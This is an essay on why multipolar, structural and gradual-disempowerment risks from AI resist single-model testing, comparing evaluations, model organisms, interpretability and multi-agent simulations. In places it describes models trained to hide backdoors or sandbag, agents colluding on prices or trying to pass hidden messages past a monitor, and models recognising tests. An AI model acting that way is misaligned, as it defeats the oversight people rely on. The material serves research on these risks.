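# Why multipolar and structural AI risks are hard to study with AI safety's standard empirical methods

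## The risks, the standard methods and the argument

AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Most of its experiments study one model at a time, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, to find out what it can do, what it tends to do, or how it works inside. But some of the harms that worry people in the field would arise from interactions among many parties. Companies competing for customers might cut back on testing, or states might hand military decisions to software because their rivals already have. A researcher could examine every model involved in such a case without finding a faulty one. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) judge in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that researchers have systematically understudied the risks from interacting AI systems. One possible reason is that the standard experiments may not capture these risks.

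### Accident, misuse and structural risk

By the late 2010s, most writers on AI policy divided AI's risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse means someone uses AI for an unethical purpose, as when a fraudster sends phishing messages in a synthetic voice. In an accident, the system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits something. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division leaves out a great deal. It directs attention to the person or machine that did the damage, which is only the last step in a causal chain, and suggests remedies aimed at a single agent, such as deterring the fraudster or making the engineer more careful. They argued that in many situations such a change would leave the level of risk about the same. They compared this to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope may matter more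 than whoever set the snow moving.

A structural risk arises from how AI changes incentives and institutions, or from how incentives and institutions shape AI, and doesn't require an accident or a malicious user. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's clearest example is nuclear deterrence, which works only as long as a state that suffers a first strike can still hit back. If AI became so good at combining sensor data that one state could track its rival's submarines and missiles, the rival would have reason to fear for its forces and, in a crisis, to escalate early, even if it only wanted to defend itself. War could follow without any AI system malfunctioning or firing a weapon. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this scenario is.

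The fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018 is a real example of how incentives influence AI. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigations later showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off because an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

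Whether that crash counts as an accident or a structural harm depends on how one defines structural risk. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that builds on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work, counts it as partly an accident and treats structure as a perspective that one can take on any risk. On that view, it makes sense to ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk, but not what proportion of AI risk is structural. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), instead treats structural risks as a category, alongside misuse, misalignment (the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent) and mistakes (it causes harm unknowingly). It counts a harm as structural if it comes from multi-agent dynamics and no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety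 controls would have prevented it. By this test the Uber crash probably isn't structural, since leaving one brake switched on might have prevented it, but the nuclear case is. The official *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses different categories (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks) and places effects on the labour market and human autonomy under systemic risks.

### Multipolar risk

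A multipolar risk is a risk of harm from interactions among several AI systems, or among the actors who deploy them, when no single system is in control. The term comes from speculation about the future of AI, where a "unipolar" scenario has one AI-enabled superpower and a "multipolar" scenario has several. Critch (2021) illustrated the idea in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* with a story about what he calls the Production Web.

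In the story, competing software firms sell tools that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that decline to use them fall behind, so the tools spread through nearly every industry. The most automated companies, in sectors such as materials, construction and utilities, close deals faster and trade more and more with one another, eventually forming a web that needs no input from other companies. Regulators lose track of how the web produces so much so cheaply. Since goods are plentiful, nobody can make a convincing legal case that the companies do harm. In the end, production uses up farmland, drinking water and other things that people need but machines don't.

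Critch then retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks automate themselves instead of being left behind. He calls this kind of process a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it tends to continue if one participant drops out and depends little on which participant carries out which step. Here the process is competitive pressure to produce, and aligning or shutting down one system or company would not be enough to stop it. Critch wants both better-aligned agents and less destructive competition.

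The Production Web is fiction, so it isn't evidence that events would take this course. Some of the problem in the story also lies within the individual systems, not only in how they interact, because the companies' real objectives are opaque networks of parameters that turn out to conflict with human survival.

Hammond and colleagues later catalogued multi-agent failures. Agents may fail to cooperate even though they share a goal (miscoordination), fail to cooperate because their goals differ (conflict), or cooperate where they should compete, as in a market (collusion). The catalogue excludes risks that would arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2025), which published the catalogue, conceded in its announcement that most of the dynamics covered had not yet emerged.

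Multipolar and structural risks overlap heavily. The nuclear case is both if rival states each deploy AI. But a risk can be multipolar without being structural. For example, two self-driving cars from different makers might collide at a junction because they follow different conventions about who gives way, even though each convention is workable on its own and no bad incentive led to the crash.

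### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humans lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces their participation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues developed the concept in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) and credit earlier versions, including Paul Christiano's 2019 account of a slow catastrophe and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis of AI risk.

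They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests fairly well partly because people control them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but mainly because these systems cannot run without people. In the US, labour has received around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of GDP. Because people do the work and spend the wages, the economy has to supply much of what they want. If AI takes over the work, these systems no longer depend on people, and people's deliberate control over them weakens too. A loss of influence over one system can then spread to the others, for example when companies that profit from automation use the money to influence legislation and public opinion.

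For example, a government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has reason to educate them and keep them productive. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which get their income from oil or similar sources and depend less on their citizens. Where people pay little tax, they participate less in politics, and the government can use its income to buy the loyalty of elites and the military. Taxes on AI profits could come to have the same effect as oil revenue. Elections might continue as before while governments have less and less need to act on the results.

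Nobody has to intend this drift, and Kulveit and colleagues stress that it can happen while each AI system successfully follows the goals its operators gave it. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy but lose their share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment would be hard to notice because growth figures could look excellent throughout. After an accident or misuse, investigators can usually find an event and a culprit or a faulty machine. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control, by contrast, as unintentional, multi-agent and non-linear, with no single agent causing a single defining event.

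The hypothesis has critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), for example, disputes the mechanisms in the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh.

### The standard methods

A single-model evaluation tests what one AI model can do or tends to do on set tasks. In the process Shah and colleagues describe for dangerous capabilities, staff first work out how a bad actor could cause severe harm with a model, then run the model on a suite of tasks that represent the abilities needed. They define a capability threshold at which misuse could occur and tie it to a score. A lower score supports the argument that the model cannot do the harm in question and needs no special safeguards. Testers can vary the model, the tasks, the safeguards and the effort they put into breaking those safeguards. The result is typically a number, and *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on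 Interaction Topology* (2026) describes current protocols as tests on fixed tasks that yield a single accuracy or fairness score. The number can mislead even for one model, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, calls for evaluations that still work when a model can tell that it is being tested.

A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw so that they can study it. The name comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice serve a similar purpose. *AuditBench* (2026) lists earlier examples: models with hidden backdoors, models that deliberately underperform in capability tests, and models that tamper with their own reward. Making one can take two stages. Researchers first train the model on synthetic documents until it shows the behaviour in certain contexts, then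 train it further to conceal the behaviour, because a model that reveals the behaviour when asked is a poor substitute for a deceptive one. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) replicates this process for four of AuditBench's implanted behaviours. Researchers can vary the flaw, the training that instils it, the strength of the concealment and the tools available to the people searching for it. Some of these studies are auditing games, in which teams try to find what the researchers implanted without being told what it is. AuditBench cites one game in which three of four teams found a hidden objective. The experimenters could score every team because they had implanted the objective themselves.

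Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to explain or predict its behaviour. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer. A researcher looks for a pattern in the activations that appears when, for example, the model is producing a false statement, and then strengthens or removes the pattern to see whether the output changes as expected. The researcher varies the input and the activations, and the result is a claim about what a particular pattern does inside the model. Shah and colleagues regard interpretability as an aid to other safeguards; for example, a monitor can read activations to detect attempts at misuse.

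### The argument

The explanation of neglect by method has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Research effort follows questions on which researchers can produce and check results.
2. The standard methods study one model at a time and cannot establish population-level outcomes.
3. The available substitutes are not yet valid enough to fill the gap.
4. So the neglect of multipolar and structural risks is partly due to method.

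The claim about research effort is about how researchers choose problems. An auditing game has a known answer, but nobody can implant a gradual loss of human influence in a society and then score several teams on whether they find it. If researchers prefer problems with checkable answers, because these lead to publications and settle disagreements, then auditing games will attract more of them. A sceptic can answer that researchers also consider funding and how urgent a problem seems to them, and that people have often worked on important questions before they had good tools for them.

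A population-level outcome is a result that belongs to a whole group, market or society, such as a price level or the human share of decisions. Several works agree that testing single models is not enough to assess such outcomes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that individually safe agents do not necessarily make a safe system, and *Emergence World* (2026) calls safety certification in isolation incomplete at best. The premise goes further and denies that the standard methods can establish population-level outcomes at all. One could object that a model's measured readiness to collude, for example, is already some evidence about a market full of copies of it.

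Researchers can also let populations of AI agents interact, use language models to simulate societies, analyse observational data, borrow methods from the study of systemic risk in finance, or build formal models. The doubt about all of these methods is their external validity, meaning whether their results would hold in the real economy or society. The Singapore Consensus describes risk-management practices for multi-agent systems as still an area of research. But whether a method is valid enough depends on its use. A simulation too crude to forecast anything might still show that a proposed mechanism cannot work, and someone who needs only that could reject the premise.

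Even qualified by "partly", the conclusion implies that researchers would have done noticeably more work on these risks if they had had a trustworthy method. That could be false even if all three premises were true. Hammond and colleagues attribute the lack of attention to the rarity of multi-agent systems in use and the unsolved problems of single agents. Shah and colleagues put structural risks out of scope because each often needs its own approach and an AI developer can do little about norms and institutions. The neglect itself is also open to dispute, since the Singapore Consensus includes adversarial testing of several agents together among its research priorities.

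## Why tests of one model do not settle what many will do

A hypothetical fishery shows why good results from single models may not carry over to a group. Ten people each own an AI agent that fishes for them in the same lake. The lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains at the end of a season doubles before the next, up to 100 tonnes. Each agent can catch at most 10 tonnes a season and faithfully maximises its owner's catch.

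If every agent takes 5 tonnes, the remaining 50 tonnes double to 100, and this can go on indefinitely. If one agent takes 10 instead, its owner gains 5 tonnes now, but only 45 tonnes remain, so the next season starts with 90 rather than 100. The owner's share of the missing 10 tonnes is 1 tonne. An agent that compares this season's gain with next season's loss will therefore take 10. It will also take 10 when the other nine already do, because taking 5 would give its owner 5 tonnes less now and only 1 tonne more next season. So all ten agents take 10, and no fish are left.

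Each of these agents would pass a test of loyalty to its owner. A tester might put one agent on a simulated lake, fix the catch of the other nine boats and check whether the agent catches as much as it can. An agent that takes 10 tonnes would pass. One that stopped at 5 would score worse, even though ten agents like it would keep the lake full. Whether the agents do harm also depends on the number of boats. Five boats that take 10 tonnes each leave 50 tonnes, which double to 100, so the same agents do no harm. With a sixth boat, the stock starts to shrink.

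*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes the same pattern in a shared energy reserve, where each withdrawal meets one agent's current demand and the harm comes from the cumulative effect of the withdrawals. The GovSim experiments have put language models in this kind of commons.

### What the standard methods hold fixed

A single-model evaluation holds nearly everything fixed except the agent. The tester writes the task, decides what counts as success, and either leaves other agents out or scripts their behaviour. The test usually ends after one task or conversation. But a lake shared by ten agents can empty because each agent's use changes what is left for the others. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that failures of this sort often need time to emerge and spread, and that question-and-answer tests generally cannot identify them.

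In a model organism study, researchers vary the model's flaw and keep its surroundings constant, which is a good way to study harm that comes from the flaw. The fishing agents have no flaw to implant. They empty the lake because they are loyal to their owners, a trait developers try to train for, and each owner keeps the whole extra catch but bears a tenth of the loss. The experimenter in a model organism study sets such incentives once, whereas in a market, rivals and customers set them and keep changing them.

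Interpretability researchers choose an input and study what the model computes from it. They might find activations that track the size of the owner's catch and show that these drive the agent's decisions. That account of the agent would be equally correct with five boats on the lake or ten. The network need not contain any information about how fast the fish breed. None of the three methods covers institutions either. If the lake had a fishing quota, its owners could keep or scrap it without changing the test results.

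Defenders of these methods can reply that they can also be applied to groups of models. Researchers could treat a whole group as the model organism, vary its structure and try out remedies. They could also read the activations of several models at once and follow a message from one to the next. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, drew on the model-organism approach to study groups. They gave twelve tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents with different roles, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025. In ten tasks, the agents had to write business proposals, in scenarios based on conduct that US federal agencies had penalised, such as discriminatory lending. In the other two, they had to write software. One was a news recommender for a site where misinformation tended to attract more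 views, and the other was a treatment policy for intensive care in which saving money meant missing cases of sepsis.

The teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. For the proposals, Shen and colleagues measured ethics as adherence to the guidelines that Anthropic publishes for Claude, and the single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect score, but a gap of 2.27 points remained when refusals were excluded. Human raters who judged a sample of the proposals blind also found a gap. The transcripts suggest how it arose. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did their part without considering ethics, and when an agent did raise a concern, the other agents ignored it and later left that agent off their emails.

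So a group can serve as a model organism, at least for teams with a common goal. The results also depend heavily on the model. With the later Claude Opus 4.5, the gap nearly closed on the proposals and the sepsis task but stayed the same size on the news task, and the two OpenAI models showed no general gap. Better single models therefore sometimes make better groups. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds that none of the group studies it reviews, including one of models trained on Claude's guidelines, establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted, so some of a team's faults may already have been present in its members. Interpretability would not be enough on its own either, because a researcher who could read every activation in all ten fishing agents would still need information about the fish stock.

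On a real lake, the agents respond to one another's catches, the owners keep agents that do well and replace the others, and the owners can change the rules. A test of one agent leaves out all three, and putting several models together reproduces only the first. Hammond and colleagues likewise list feedback loops and selection pressures as separate risk factors.

### Feedback between agents

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 scenarios built to observe how agents affect one another. Each has fixed rules and a measure of failure that the researchers chose in advance. They then varied things like the agents' instructions, the incentives, or who could message whom.

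In one scenario, which resembles the fishery, five agents share a server that supplies 20 units of computing power per round, and each agent requests between 2 and 8. If requests total more than 20, the server cuts every allocation steeply. Each agent gets 4 if all five request 4, but only 2 if all five request 8. But an agent that requests 8 while the others request 4 gets about 5.6, leaving the others with 2.8 each. Huang and colleagues told some groups to put their own tasks first, some to put the shared limit first, and some to pursue both without ranking them. The groups that put their own tasks first wasted the most, but none of the three instructions eliminated the overload, even though the agents received a report on the cuts after every round.

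In another scenario, three sellers offer identical goods that cost 10 to supply, and the lowest price wins the sale, so competition should push the price down to about 10. The sellers could message each other over ten rounds. Huang and colleagues counted a run as collusion if prices trended upwards or stayed high. They saw this in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five when the instructions also recommended long-term thinking, and in three of five when they added a patient personality. With so few runs, the differences could be due to chance, and a rising price doesn't prove that the sellers were coordinating. Some feared behaviour never appeared. In all ten runs of another test, a sender and a receiver with no agreed code failed to get a hidden number past a monitor. Those runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so they offer little assurance that stronger models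 would also fail.

Huang and colleagues also compared one model with several. On its own, OpenAI's GPT-4o always asked for clarification when a request was ambiguous. In pipelines of agents that booked trips or placed trades, it failed to ask in all four conditions, with three runs in each. One pipeline picked a Springfield without asking which one the user meant. The failure presumably came from the role and instructions of the first agent in each pipeline rather than from a group effect, because that agent read the user's request before any other agent had acted. A test of one model with the same instructions could have caught it.

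A study in a gridworld, a simple simulated world of squares, raises a similar doubt about whether researchers always need several models to find harm to others. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a simulated user, a bystander and an AI assistant on a five-by-five grid. The user and the bystander walk towards goals, which reappear elsewhere once reached, and boxes can block their way. The assistant learns to help the user, mostly by moving boxes.

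The study measures each person's empowerment, meaning how much their own actions determine what happens next. Formally, this is the mutual information $I(A_{0:2}; S_3 \mid S_0)$, which is how much a person's next three actions, $A_{0:2}$, reveal about the resulting state of the grid, $S_3$, given the present state, $S_0$. A person shut in a corner has almost no empowerment. Yang and colleagues say that an assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's empowerment over a whole episode is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random. They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant, and trained assistants with two different objectives. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

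| What the assistant can do | Objective: maximise the user's empowerment | Objective: infer the user's goal and serve it |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The 96% comes from assistants that froze the bystander for three steps at a time. Yang and colleagues suspect that the assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that got in the way of the user's goal. The assistant that maximised empowerment already modelled the bystander as moving at random, which may have given it less reason to interfere.

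These percentages count how often the bystander lost empowerment, not how much. They are also hard to interpret because the baseline assistant, which moves boxes at random, will sometimes free a trapped bystander by accident, so a trained assistant that merely leaves the bystander trapped can count as disempowering. The bystander plans its route by a fixed method and never adapts to the assistant, so there is little of the mutual adjustment that empties the lake. The study shows that testers who care about third parties have to include them in the test and measure what happens to them, since scoring only the user's success would have missed the harm. Finding that harm took only one learning agent.

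### Testing for prerequisites

Tests of single models could perhaps tell us much more about groups, because group failures have prerequisites. Agents cannot collude through hidden messages, for instance, unless they can write messages that a monitor won't notice, and a tester can check that skill in one model. Cecilia Elena Tilli develops this idea in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*. She would rather measure properties such as altruism, patience and trustworthiness one at a time, over many different tasks, and work out how each affects what happens in groups than rely on toy games with current language models. She argues that such games are poor evidence about how advanced agents will behave. They are very simple, they probably appeared in the models' training data, and rewording them can change the result even when the incentives stay the same. A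 model may also cooperate only because it is too weak a strategist to do otherwise, or because it recognises a test.

The fishery example supports her view. Once we know how far ahead each agent looks and how the fish breed, we can work out, without running ten agents together, that the lake will run out of fish.

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) tested 41 models in six economic games and found that their cooperative behaviour predicted how well teams of them later did on scientific work. The games already test coordination and sharing, though, so they differ quite a bit from the usual test of one model on its own. General capability seems to predict group performance less well. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), groups of ten copies of the same model worked together for 20 rounds, and across eight models the correlation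 between capability and group performance was only 0.16. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50% of the best possible result, while the more capable o3 reached only 17%. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but a developer could not have predicted from capability scores that o3 would do worse than o3-mini.

Testing models for the capabilities a failure requires is most useful when they lack them. If a model cannot hide a message, that rules out one route to collusion, at least for that model. If it can, we still don't know whether any model will collude that way. Some failures, such as overfishing, require no unusual skill.

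To make a forecast from a list of properties, a researcher also has to know how the properties combine. In the fishery, that knowledge came from the breeding rule and the number of boats. In a real market, researchers have to get it by studying the population. Tilli lists this as work to be done and accepts that simulations could help check predictions, but she warns that an agent may show a property in one group and not in another. Tests of individual agents can also miss a bias that appears only in the group. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) cites work in which populations of agents developed strong collective biases although the individual agents had none.

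The second premise should therefore be weaker. Single-model tests alone cannot establish a population-level outcome, but they can provide some of the evidence needed to forecast one.

### Selection among agents and firms

Suppose nine agents take 5 tonnes and one takes 10, and none of them changes its behaviour. At the end of the season, the other nine owners see the larger catch, and some switch to the supplier of the agent that took it. If this goes on, agents that take 10 will come to dominate the lake, although every agent still does what it did in its test. Competition can change which firms dominate in the same way, as in Critch's Production Web, even if no manager changes course.

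An experiment that puts ten models together won't show the effects of selection unless it includes a rule for replacing those that do poorly. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) adds such a rule by simulating cultural evolution, in which strategies that perform well spread by imitation over many generations. In large groups, this imitation tended to drive the population towards poor collective outcomes. A model could rank highly on standard evaluations and still produce strategies that undermined cooperation once many agents used them.

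*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) combines tests of individual models with selection. It measures how well a model responds to partners who never change their behaviour, then treats each model as one strategy in a mixed population. The design also accounts for prompts that can make agents look cooperative when they aren't. Stating a group target and a number of rounds hints at an equal split, so an agent that only copies the hint will look cooperative whatever the incentives are.

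Tests of single models are useful here because they describe the competing strategies. But the replacement rule is an assumption, and it can decide the result. Owners might choose a fishing agent by last season's catch, by price, or by its supplier's reputation on other lakes. If they avoided suppliers whose agents had emptied a lake, selection would favour restraint. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* therefore presents its results as signs of risk rather than precise predictions. Researchers have to look outside the simulation to learn how customers and investors really choose.

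### Changes in the institutions

A quota of 5 tonnes with a heavy enough fine would save the lake without any change to the agents. In an experiment, the researchers would fix the quota. On a real lake, the owners could campaign to raise it or stop paying the inspector, and those with the largest catches would have the most money to spend on campaigning. Kulveit and colleagues point to similar pressures today: AI companies have a financial reason to resist some regulation, and states compete over AI for economic and strategic advantage. They expect these incentives to strengthen as the value of AI becomes clearer.

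Researchers can use groups of agents to test a given institution. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* gives the example of a prediction market, where participants bet on future events. If agents there copy the earliest bets and drown out minority views, the operator could try showing the overall position only after a delay. A LessWrong post, *system level safety evaluations*, describes an attempt to test markets of this kind as a source of information for democratic decisions, with some agents instructed to act as adversaries. The institutions broke down only when the share of adversaries was very high, but this is weak reassurance because the adversaries kept drifting back to cooperation despite their instructions. Trials like these can show how well a set of rules holds up, but they show much less about how firms, voters and officials would rewrite the rules over twenty years, because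 much of the money and power behind such changes comes from outside the trial.

A hopeful objection to this whole line of argument is that institutions can also change for the better. An agent that served its owner well would warn that the lake was heading for ruin and help to negotiate a way out. All ten owners would be better off with 5 tonnes every season than with 10 tonnes once. Suppose they agree to take 5 each, and that after any breach everyone will take as much as they can. A cheat would get 10 tonnes this season, 9 the next and then nothing, while an owner who kept the agreement would have 20 tonnes by the end of the fourth season and could expect more. Capable agents might make such agreements easier to draw up and monitor.

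Game theory partly supports this. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* presents a theorem about games with a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. If every player strictly prefers some other outcome to the equilibrium, any one of four cooperation mechanisms can sustain that outcome, even among entirely selfish players. But somebody has to put the mechanism in place, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a language model will recognise the better outcome or choose it. In *CoopEval*'s experiments, recent models consistently defected in dilemmas they played only once.

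Whether the owners would reach an agreement and keep it depends on how many of them there are, who can check the catches and who can enforce the penalty. A test of one agent's loyalty measures none of these things, so its results would be the same whether or not the owners reached an agreement. The prospect of bargaining may be a good reason to expect less harm, but it gives no reason to trust single-model tests.

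Bargaining also works best for people who take part in it and have something to offer. Yang and colleagues found 106 layouts in which an assistant trained to maximise the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander. They then tried an assistant that gave both people's empowerment equal weight. It increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but it significantly reduced the user's reward. A self-interested user would accept that loss only if the bystander could offer something in return. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about gradual disempowerment, more and more people would end up in the bystander's position, with little to offer.

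## What a test of a population-level claim has to show

Tests of single models can supply only part of the evidence for a population-level outcome, so researchers need other methods for the rest and a standard for judging those methods. For example, suppose economists want to predict wages ten years after AI becomes able to do most office work. They write a program that simulates 10,000 workers and 500 firms. Every simulated month, each firm compares the cost of a worker with the cost of an AI system for each job, and hires or lays off workers accordingly. Workers who lose their jobs look for new ones and gradually accept lower pay.

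### Internal, construct and external validity

Internal validity is the extent to which a difference in an experiment's results comes from what the experimenter changed. Suppose average pay ends up 12% lower in runs with cheap AI than in runs with expensive AI. If the runs are otherwise alike, and there are enough of them to rule out chance, cheap AI caused the lower pay inside the simulation. But suppose language models play the workers, and their instructions mention "a time of upheaval" only in the cheap-AI runs. That phrase alone might make them accept lower offers, and the economists couldn't separate its effect from that of cheap AI.

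Construct validity is the extent to which a measurement captures the concept it is named after. The program might report wages as the average pay of everyone who has a job. Suppose five workers earn $20 an hour and five earn $40, for an average of $30. If firms replace four of the lower-paid workers with AI, average pay among the remaining six rises to almost $37, although total pay has fallen from $300 to $220 an hour and four people earn nothing. Construct validity is harder to achieve in studies of gradual disempowerment, which need a measure of influence. Wages are a doubtful one, since people could stay wealthy while losing influence.

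External validity is the extent to which a result also holds in the target system, the part of the real world that the researchers want to learn about. In a simulated economy, firms may never invent a new occupation, and workers may never vote for a tax on automation. Either omission could make wages fall in every run of the program even if they would not fall in the real economy.

### Verification, calibration and validation

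Verification means checking that the code does what the economists intended. They could run the program with one firm and one worker and compare the result with a hand calculation, or confirm that the wages firms pay add up to the wages workers receive. A program can pass such checks even if the theory behind it is wrong.

Calibration means fitting a model's parameters to data. The economists don't know how quickly unemployed people lower the pay they will accept, so they might try many values and keep the one that makes simulated wages best match actual wages from 2000 to 2015. A close fit for those years is then expected, because they chose the value to produce it.

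Validation means comparing the model with data that were not used to fit it, such as wages from 2016 to 2025. The economists can use those data for validation only once. If they adjust the model after a poor match and retest it until the match improves, they have calibrated it to the later years too and need new data. Journals can cause the same problem by publishing only the models that happened to match.

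When a model passes, the US National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) calls for a statement of which quantity the model predicts, how accurately, and under what conditions, rather than simply the label "validated". For example, the economists might claim that their model predicts the median wage three years ahead to within 4% in countries where firms automate no more than a tenth of jobs in that time.

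Researchers should also compare the accuracy of their predictions with that of a simple rule. In the council's example of daily high temperatures in Norman, Oklahoma, 90% fell within 6°F of the National Weather Service's forecast. When the prediction was simply the previous day's high, the margin for 90% of days was 14°F. Wages usually change slowly, so an error of 4% would be unimpressive if predicting no change did equally well.

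### Four uses of a model

How much of this evidence a model needs depends on what it is used for. It needs the least when it is used only to show that something can happen. For example, someone might claim that wages cannot fall while output grows, because firms need customers who can afford their goods. A single run in which both happen would refute the claim, provided the code is correct and the person accepts the model's assumptions. Similarly, the fishery example shows that ten loyal agents can do harm, but it doesn't estimate how often such agents would.

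A model can also help explain a mechanism, but researchers then have to show that the effect depends on the proposed cause and doesn't need finely tuned parameters, and they need outside evidence that the cause operates in the real world. Suppose language models run the firms in the simulation, wages fall, and the economists suspect that firms automate because they see their rivals do it. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, propose a suitable test. The economists would replace the language models with simple rules that make firms automate just as often, but at random and without regard to their rivals. If wages fell by the same amount, copying would explain little of the fall.

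Different models can fit the same wage data, so a model that explains past wages should ideally reproduce several patterns at once, such as how long people stay unemployed and the differences between regions. Taillandier and colleagues would use language models in explanatory research only as limited parts of a simulation whose other rules researchers can inspect.

To compare policies, the model has to get the difference between them right, which it can do even if it gets the level wrong. Suppose the average wage would really be $30 an hour with a wage subsidy and $28 with a retraining programme. A model that overstates every wage by 10% gives $33 and $30.80, and still ranks the subsidy first. Errors that affect the policies differently don't cancel. If employers respond to a subsidy by offering lower pay, and the model leaves this out, it will overstate wages under the subsidy but not under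 retraining. The economists therefore need evidence of how people respond to each policy, perhaps from earlier subsidies and training schemes. They should also check that the ranking holds for other plausible values of the uncertain parameters.

Forecasting needs a record of predictions made before anyone knew the outcomes, along with an estimate of the likely error. It can work without the right mechanism. People could predict how much a gas would expand when heated long before they could explain it by the motion of molecules, but they had tested the rule in conditions like those in which they used it. Nobody has a record of tested predictions for an economy in which AI does most office work, so a forecast of wages there would have to rest on trust in the mechanism. A model that explains past wages well may still forecast badly, because it may have fitted accidents that won't recur. Taillandier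 and colleagues judge that, without further constraints, precise numerical forecasts from language-model agents currently have no methodological support.

### A target that does not exist yet

The most serious difficulty with multipolar and structural risks is that much of the target system doesn't exist yet. The National Research Council illustrates a similar problem with falling balls. Researchers drop a bowling ball, a basketball and a baseball from heights of up to 60 metres, fit a model of gravity and air resistance to the times, and use it to predict how long a softball will take to fall 100 metres. There is some reason to trust the prediction, because the softball's size and density lie within the range of the other balls. But its surface is different, and none of the balls were dropped from above 60 metres. The council says it is an open research question how much uncertainty to add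 for such differences.

The wage forecast is a much longer extrapolation. The economists have data from an economy in which AI did little of the work, and they want to predict wages in one in which it does a great deal. By then firms might buy mainly from other firms' AI agents, and governments might tax different things. Even if the economists validated their program on every year up to the present, they would not have tested it under those conditions.

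Outcomes may also take decades to appear. The weather service can check its forecasts every day, but a twenty-year wage forecast made in 2026 cannot be checked until 2046. A century has room for only five non-overlapping periods of that length. And because there is only one world, nobody can compare it with the same world without AI.

People react to predictions, too. If a respected model forecasts a collapse in accountants' pay, fewer students may train as accountants, and the resulting shortage may keep pay up. The forecast would then fail because people believed it, even if it would have been correct had it stayed unpublished. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a related problem, in which deploying AI agents changes their environment so that it no longer matches the one developers tested them in. In its example, a booking agent passes its tests in a marketplace with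 a handful of similar agents. Six months later it is competing for scarce slots with dozens of agents from many providers, whose strategies have adapted.

Language models playing the workers or firms may also recognise that they are in an experiment and behave differently than they would in a real market. This weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. As *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out, one example is enough to show that an agent has a capability. Showing that the agent lacks it would take exhaustive testing, during which the agent might hide the capability.

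### Comparison with climate science and macroeconomics

Climate scientists face many of the same difficulties. There is only one Earth, warming takes decades, and nobody has measured the modern climate at three degrees warmer than it is now. But their models rest partly on physical laws, such as the conservation of energy, that will still hold in a warmer world. They also avoid predicting how people will react by treating emissions as an input and calculating the warming that would follow from each of several emission paths.

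The economists could likewise calculate wages for several assumed speeds of automation. But the two would be harder to separate, because wages affect how fast firms automate. If pay falls far enough, keeping a worker may become cheaper than buying the AI system.

Macroeconomists are in a position closer to that of researchers who study AI's effects on society, since both have few laws they can trust in new conditions. For instance, a relationship between inflation and unemployment may break down once a central bank tries to exploit it, because firms and workers change their expectations. But macroeconomists have records of many recessions in many countries, and the people who lived through them resemble the people who will face the next one. AI researchers can't rely on a similar resemblance, because developers replace models every few months and nobody has yet built the agents that might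 run firms in 2046.

Researchers can copy today's AI agents, reset them and run the same market a hundred times, which macroeconomists can't do with people. Some constraints also hold in any economy. For example, one person's spending is another's income, so researchers can reject a scenario in which total spending and total income differ.

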